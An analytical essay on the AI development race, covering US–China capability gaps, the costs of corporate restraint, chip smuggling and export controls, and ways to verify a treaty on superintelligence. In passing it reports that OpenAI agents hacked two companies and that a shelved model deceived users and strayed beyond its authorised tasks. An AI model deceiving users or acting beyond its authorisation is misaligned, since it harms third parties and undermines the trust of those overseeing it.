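Two rival developers may each believe they are the more careful one, though at most one can be right. Suppose each has an even chance of leading and an actual risk of 0.2, but thinks the other's risk is 0.4. Each calculates a total risk of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. Each then calculates that dropping some precautions would raise its chance of leading to 0.7 and its own risk to 0.25. The total would fall to 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.295, so cutting corners appears to make the world slightly safer. Both do it, their chances of leading stay at 50%, and the real risk rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Both developers were trying to reduce the total risk and did the arithmetic correctly, but each overestimated the other's risk.

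This mistake is easy to make, because staff know their own company's good intentions and see mostly the rival's product launches. Good intentions can also erode. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026) groups Anthropic's idea, that a safety-minded lab should build the most powerful AI first and set the norms, with founding ideals such as Google's "don't be evil". Growth and competition eroded many of those ideals, though the essay recommends holding idealists to their word instead of becoming cynical. Two Anthropic employees who resigned in late summer 2026 expressed similar doubts. Business Standard reports that Jacob Coxon warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control, and that Jon Benton said AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

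Governments can make the same mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. Those officials would still regard their own country as the responsible one.

An outside comparison is a better guide than a developer's opinion of itself. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored close together and well above the other companies. Grades are not probabilities of disaster, but if they are roughly right, the three leaders are in the upper rows of the table of thresholds when compared with one another. Any of them could accept a considerably weaker competitive position relative to the other two in return for a real gain in safety. Their fear of a careless winner is better founded when one of the low scorers would benefit instead.

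## How much does restraint cost in practice, and would rivals join it?

How much time a careful developer can give up depends on how far ahead it is. Testers now measure these leads in months. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up some time for safety, which gives some evidence of what happens when a leading company holds back.

### How far behind are the followers?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, the top-scoring model has always been American, and Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. This lag is roughly the time since the leading American models reached the Chinese models' current score. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored about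 153.5.

The lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a separate measure. Epoch AI compares these models with closed ones, which people can use only through the company that made them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a newer Epoch comparison for the autumn.

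| Tester | Period | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese models with US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with leading US models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mid-2026 | Chinese open-weight models with closed ones | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
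| Epoch AI | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

According to Tom's Hardware, the gap may since have grown to nine months because US rules now make it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. The gap's trend is harder to establish than its average size. CAISI described a widening gap in the spring, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

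The American lead over China looks much smaller on some tests than on others. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. A gap in points doesn't show how far behind a model is in time, and a test that most leading models do well on can't separate them. On Artificial Analysis's broader index, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and the best American one 65.

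A model can also match its rivals in one skill and be far behind in another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding in July, which prompted Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Offensive hacking matters more for safety, and British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models there by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

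Computing power is one reason the gap persists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

### What a seven-month lead can buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei uses these figures to set a limit on how much American companies can slow down. If they slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

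Suppose the lead is *L* months, Chinese developers keep their present speed, and American ones slow to a fraction *r* of theirs. The two sides draw level after *L*/(1 − *r*) months. With a lead of seven months:

| American speed | Months until China draws level | Progress postponed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 | 7 months' worth |
| Half speed | 14 | 7 months' worth |
| 80% of normal speed | 35 | 7 months' worth |

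On these assumptions, the United States can't postpone more than seven months' worth of progress without falling behind, whether it uses up its lead quickly or slowly. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which would require China to slow down as well.

The assumption that Chinese developers would keep their speed is doubtful. Many believe that some of them improve their models partly by distillation, or training on the answers of a better model, though several of the companies deny it. If they depend on it, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. They would also have to make more discoveries themselves as they caught up. The calculation may therefore understate how long the lead would last.

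Another kind of restraint is to withhold a model because it is good at hacking, which gives defenders time to fix their software. The company's lead over open-weight models, about four to seven months by the estimates above, limits that time. Once an equally capable open-weight model appears, anyone can run it and remove its safeguards.

### Safeguards and paperwork are cheap

The best-documented safeguards are Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an early version increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, Anthropic reported that a redesigned version added about 1% to computing and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The early increase in computing was large enough to matter commercially,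 and the redesign cut it by more than nine-tenths. This computing goes to running a model rather than developing one, so the filters hardly delay the next model.

Nobody can yet measure what the EU's rules for high-risk AI will cost, because they have not taken effect. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, or about 4%, before paying for any outside check. That forecast was based on a draft of the law, and companies have since had to pay lawyers to prepare for deadlines that later moved.

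The wages of compliance staff are a small expense for a frontier developer. Employing 100 people solely on compliance at $700,000 each would cost $70 million a year, or 0.7% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion. Delaying a model's release would cost far more, but the laws now in force mostly require documents and reports and don't make developers wait.

In 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because they thought its abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. These were the longest delays the US government imposed that year, and neither came from an AI safety law. They affected the two leading American companies, and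 both were still at the frontier in November.

### Three times a company held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It limited the model to selected partners until June. OpenAI did not wait, and released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the announcement. GPT-5.5 scored 158 on Epoch's index, against 156 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. But OpenAI's public models had already been slightly ahead in March, so the delay can't explain the whole difference. By late November Anthropic had the highest-ranked public model.

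OpenAI's halt followed a July attack in which its agents hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Axios later described the halt as covering only parts of the company's frontier development. OpenAI said that no model it planned to release soon was involved in the attack. It shut down and encrypted the unreleased prototype that was involved, and restricted researchers' access to it.

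About six weeks after disclosing the attack, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which observers called a generational leap. Within days it announced that a still more powerful model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI kept its place at the frontier despite the halt. However, several outside experts told Fortune that the July attack may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this by the end of July. If the experts are right, the policy called for a more thorough stop than the one OpenAI made.

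The third case is OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November, about a month after the planned release, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. We can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have ranked higher in October.

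Rivals showed no sign of waiting for OpenAI. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis. A company that wanted to match OpenAI's restraint might have held back a release. But these releases are weak evidence that rivals saw OpenAI's restraint as an opportunity, because they had probably planned most of them before OpenAI changed its schedule, and OpenAI had not asked anyone to join it.

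### What a few weeks can tell us about a year

These cases are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down without losing its position. Two companies slowed down for weeks to a few months, and neither fell out of the leading group. Amodei goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to act on its principles. He has an interest in making this claim, and he gives no total.

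In two of the three cases, the company delayed a release while its researchers could carry on with the next model, but a long pause in training would stop that work too. The delays were also shorter than most estimates of the lead over China, and everyone could expect them to end soon. A postponed launch gives investors little reason to sell and researchers little reason to leave, but a company that stopped for two years might lose both.

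Companies are also more likely to hold back a model when doing so costs them little. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived its users and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Such a model is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so shelving it may have served OpenAI's commercial interest. Anthropic withheld Mythos because it was too capable, which is better evidence of real sacrifice.

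Finally, a company that pauses for a month now gives up more progress than it used to. At the doubled speed METR found at Anthropic, a month's pause forgoes what used to be two months of progress. If AI takes over more of the research, a developer that stops could fall behind by more than the length of its pause, and past delays would then be a poor guide to the effects of future ones.

### What the companies have agreed to

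On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees, followed on 28 July. It asked only for US support in developing pacing tools, and no signatory promised to slow down or asked anyone else to do so yet.

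The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to write it. Few people from Musk's xAI signed, if any, and Mowshowitz calls that company the one conspicuous absence. He also reprints a count of signatures from the evening of the day it came out:

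| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. They also understate support near the top of the companies, and more people signed later.

The signatories do not all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a plan to a panic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanism voluntarily before the government steps in. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they don't want a pause but do want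 the option of one later. The statement is therefore evidence that many senior people would like a joint slowdown to be possible, but not that their employers would accept one when it began to cost them money.

OpenAI signed another letter that month, this one supporting open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed, with OpenAI joining late. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories argue that relying only on closed models concentrates risk in a few companies. That is a fair point, but developers can't take back a model once they have published its weights, so wider release would make any later slowdown harder to enforce.

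Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the case for expecting rivals to follow a good example. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In September he promised to admit outside evaluators whatever other companies did, and Altman quickly matched the promise. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the heads or founders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed an accord at the White House. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, it commits each company to internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of its board.

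This is the clearest instance in 2026 of competitors matching a unilateral commitment. The match is loose, because the accord asks only for an outside auditor, not one with a desk and a staff badge. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies have shown that they will follow each other in accepting inspection, which takes them little time, but the accord does not cover the pace of development.

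In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, though he now wanted it to go more slowly. He proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, so the proposal is better evidence that Anthropic would slow down alongside them than that it would do so alone.

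### "The Chinese won't pause"

The US government's main argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Trump took the same position after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the country was at least a year ahead, and perhaps two.

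The two men's statements are hard to reconcile. If the United States leads China by a year or more, it could delay its progress by a year without falling behind. Bessent's argument is stronger if the lead is seven months, which is Epoch's figure, and it is stronger against a long pause than a short one.

Bessent's prediction about China is also untested, because Washington has not publicly offered Beijing a joint pause. His remark is about what China would do if the United States paused alone, whereas the proposals from Anthropic and the employees are about a joint pause. A government that would carry on while its rival stopped might still agree to stop if its rival did.

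### How China treats its own developers

The Chinese government already restricts the release of AI products. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could sway opinion, which in practice includes chatbots. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content. The requirements for release show that the government is able and willing to hold back a product. But much of what officials look for is political content, and the measures don't apply to models that companies don't offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a very dangerous system without breaking them.

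The developers' own precautions look weaker than those of the American leaders. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot had announced that it would publish the weights, and stronger safeguards would then have had limited value because users can remove them from a downloaded model.

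Some Chinese companies and institutes support international work on safety. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, had contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance, and having the means to shut a system down. It also recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations, check one another's safety commitments and share incident reports. No contributors are listed from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu, which make some of China's strongest models. The report does not represent any government, excludes military uses, and does not include a slowdown among its main proposals.

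Official Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay were hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping advanced chips from it and making the American lead as large as possible. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to accept second place. The reaction shows that Beijing dislikes those terms, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would accept equal ones.

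### What the two governments wrote down

At the Washington summit in September, the US and China committed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' descriptions of these commitments, each a few sentences long. The texts are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", and has the next exchange taking place "by" November instead of "in" November.

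The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô notes in *Mỹ* that neither government said what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. Officials had given the idea some thought, since Bessent had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents when he spoke to China's vice premier the weekend before. The presidents apparently gave it less thought, as Trump said they had not spent much time on AI and that most of the discussion was about his decision to rename it.

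Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi had used much the same words at the White House in September.

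Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained which operations are "major", how much a person must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the presidents met, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

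An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, officials would need a quick way to say it was an accident. Regular talks might also lead to something more ambitious. But neither government has yet accepted any limit on how fast its companies develop AI, so the talks provide almost no evidence that either would join a slowdown. They do show that both will discuss the dangers while they compete, which is more than Bessent's remark suggests.

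### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Some researchers think statements like Bessent's are self-fulfilling. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even when no race is under way, because it makes rivals feel insecure, encourages them to cut corners and makes it harder for them to talk. The argument is strongest if the two countries are in a stag hunt, because an official who says the other side will never stop removes their own country's reason to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, such statements would make little difference.

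In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, describes how the belief that China is about to win survives evidence against it. Chinese models have trailed throughout the past year, yet people keep finding other reasons to believe it. On a visit to Washington, she heard several times that the United States should extend its lead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large the lead would have to be.

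She examines several of these reasons. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Some well-known Chinese researchers have gone home, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI, because no lead will ever feel safe.

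A large American lead might also make China race harder. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Bessent believes that falling behind would leave the United States at China's mercy. If Chinese leaders fear the same of America, they have the same reason he does to refuse a pause.

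Better language would not end the competition, because much of it is commercial. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models on the Chinese market, where developers are fighting a price war, and American companies compete at least as hard. These companies would have reasons to hurry even if neither government ever mentioned the other. But only governments can decide whether to seek an agreement, and officials' beliefs about the other side matter a great deal to that decision. Bessent's belief may be correct, but he has not tested it by making an offer. Each time he repeats it, he makes an offer harder for Washington to make and for Beijing to believe.

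## Can governments detect and stop those who refuse?

Neither the United States nor China would keep to a joint slowdown for long if it suspected the other of secretly continuing development. Most plans for detecting violations focus on computing hardware because the other ingredients of AI are much easier to hide. An engineer can carry an algorithm across a border in their head, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Advanced chips are physical objects, and frontier developers run thousands of them in large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity.

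Very few companies can make AI chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants run the process used to make most AI chips. Those plants need machines that only ASML produces. China has its own supply chain that makes some notable chips, but nobody could easily build another supply chain in secret.

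The United States has used this bottleneck against China since October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced chips. Unlike a treaty, these controls don't have China's agreement, but they are still the best evidence of how well a government can keep track of AI chips.

### How many chips got through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. The smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power, and roughly match what xAI had at the time. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

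Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their apparent sales, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the first figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is 25%, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

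Other estimates vary widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. That could mean 1.5 million chips or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in a statement to Tom's Hardware (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*) and said that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent, but that figure leaves out undetected smuggling.

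Trade statistics also suggest that much goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Tracing particular shipments is much harder. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that the research group C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments over three years, worth about $13.4 million in total.

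The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the controls. In the 2024 financial year it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff, and it oversees many American exports besides chips. In one case, prosecutors allege that an intermediary company bought $2.5 billion of servers, about 13 times that budget, and that at least $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks. The defendants have not been convicted.

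The government also kept changing what it wanted BIS to enforce. In May 2025 the Trump administration reversed Biden-era limits on exports to many countries. That August it announced a deal to let Nvidia and a competitor sell some chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In January 2026 BIS said it would consider sales of the more powerful H200 chip case by case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the president and senators for access to the Chinese market, arguing that the restrictions had not slowed China down.

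### Chips for rent

Chinese companies could use AI chips without smuggling them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains why this seemed legal. An October 2023 rule banned sending chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted.

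A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts that threshold to about 750 H100s. The rule also covers companies from about 20 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Suppliers must find out whether a data centre serves such customers, and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That deadline falls in mid-February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the rule works.

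A court might also reject it. As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity, and supported a bill to give it power over remote access. It now says that its 2023 rule banned the practice all along. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have an obvious reason to sue.

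The data centres advertised their services, so discovering this gap required no spying, but the United States still took three years to decide whether it objected. This is an example of the first kind of failure in the general objection to AI governance, in which an institution doesn't use the information it has.

### What Huang told the Senate

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies. He said the culprit was somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer" and that Nvidia had not knowingly broken the law.

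Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still looking into it. More than two years after the investigation began, officials have not publicly established where all the chips are.

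Senators from both parties doubted Huang's account. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, who had questioned Nvidia's top lawyer the day before, said the company probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren also blamed the government. Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* records her saying that the Commerce Department approved Nvidia's exports and reportedly silenced investigators, and that Nvidia's lobbying kept tighter controls out of the previous year's defence bill. These are accusations by a political opponent of the administration, but the lobbying was public.

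Nvidia has promised a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and tracking software. Two bills that would tighten the controls, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

### Did the controls fail?

According to Epoch AI, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggling raised that total by roughly half, or more than doubled it at the top of the range. But Chinese companies would probably have bought far more if they had been free to order from Nvidia, and a shortage of computing power is one reason they remain months behind.

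A country that wants to preserve a lead can accept a leak of this size, but the same leak would undermine an agreement to stop everyone from building a dangerous system, because 660,000 chips are enough to equip a frontier developer. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside the agreement, not their share of the world's total.

A treaty that included China would have one large advantage over export controls, because Chinese police would be looking for dealers in restricted Nvidia chips. Selling those chips is legal inside China now, so dealers there trade fairly openly. The main remaining worry would be that the Chinese state itself might break the agreement, and China would have the same worry about the United States.

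### How small a site could matter?

How hard it is to detect a hidden site depends on how much damage the site could do. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the training limit in their proposed agreement. The table extends their calculation to larger sites, assuming that chips work just as efficiently in large groups. The 10^26 column uses the threshold in California's SB 53. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find each site.

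| H100s at the site | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly quite hard |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Hard |

DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. A secret site with 1,000 chips could repeat that training run in five weeks, and governments might not find it. The same site would need three years for a run of 10^26 operations. Hardware monitoring is therefore much better at stopping secret attempts to reach the frontier with current methods than at stopping people from reproducing older models.

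### Six ways to check

A chip register lists who owns which chips and where they are. Inspectors can compare it with manufacturers' sales records, and a mismatch shows that chips are missing. A similar mismatch arose with Megaspeed, which reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China. A register also omits any chips its compilers never knew about, such as those from an undeclared factory. No international register exists, although Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it rents abroad, but with confidence only to within a factor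 of ten.

Physical inspections can confirm the entries in a register. A data centre is easy to recognise from inside, and an inspector can count the chips. But inspectors have to know which building to visit, and a visit doesn't show what the chips were computing last month. Inspectors can also be fooled, as prosecutors allege auditors were in the $2.5 billion server case. Suppliers and American officials already carry out some checks on buyers, but no international body inspects AI data centres.

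Monitoring power use works best on large sites, which governments can already find this way. An H200 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite that measures heat. A thousand need 0.7 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Inside a declared data centre, measurements of power and network traffic could also help tell training from ordinary use, because training with 2025 methods requires much faster connections between chips. Scher and colleagues say research on recognising what the chips are doing is still at an early stage.

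Checks built into the chips could reveal more with fewer visits. A chip might report its location, record the kind of work it does, or stop working unless an inspector renews its licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to withstand covert tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, while less secure ones could be ready in months. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Nvidia has since worked on software for locating its chips, and Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Huang told senators the company was deploying a tracking program called Fleet Intelligence. Such software relies on honest customers to install it and is far less secure than a mechanism that a hostile government couldn't remove. It also doesn't address the millions of older chips.

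Whistleblowers can report what no instrument measures, such as a project's purpose or a falsified declaration. A secret training run needs skilled people, and some of them may fear the result. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. However, a small and loyal team may never produce an informant, especially in a country that imprisons informants. The EU protects people who report breaches of its AI Act, but no international scheme offers AI whistleblowers asylum.

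Intelligence agencies have the most developed tools, including satellites, intercepted communications and informants. They can look for undeclared sites, even in countries that have signed no agreement. But they often can't publish what they know without exposing how they learned it, so other governments have to take their accusations on trust. Governments also don't always act on what their agencies find. SemiAnalysis claims that its estimate of how much hardware had entered China was similar to the Commerce Department's. If so, officials knew about very large-scale smuggling while the administration was relaxing the controls.

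None of these methods would be reliable alone, but a cheat has to escape all of them. Suppose four methods each have an independent 40% chance of exposing a hidden site within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%. The same arithmetic applied to Oakland's 70 agreements, except that here each extra step makes the cheat more likely to fail. As with Oakland, the result needs caution because the chances aren't really independent. A government that can hide a project from satellites has probably thought about whistleblowers too.

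### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have combined these methods in a full draft treaty. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which they think might take decades. They don't claim that governments are ready to sign the treaty.

The draft limits both training and the ownership of chips:

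| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10^23 operations |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in declared, monitored sites |

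The limit on training is so strict that between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and owners could keep their chips, but developers could not build anything much larger without a special exemption. The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, while permitting AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis.

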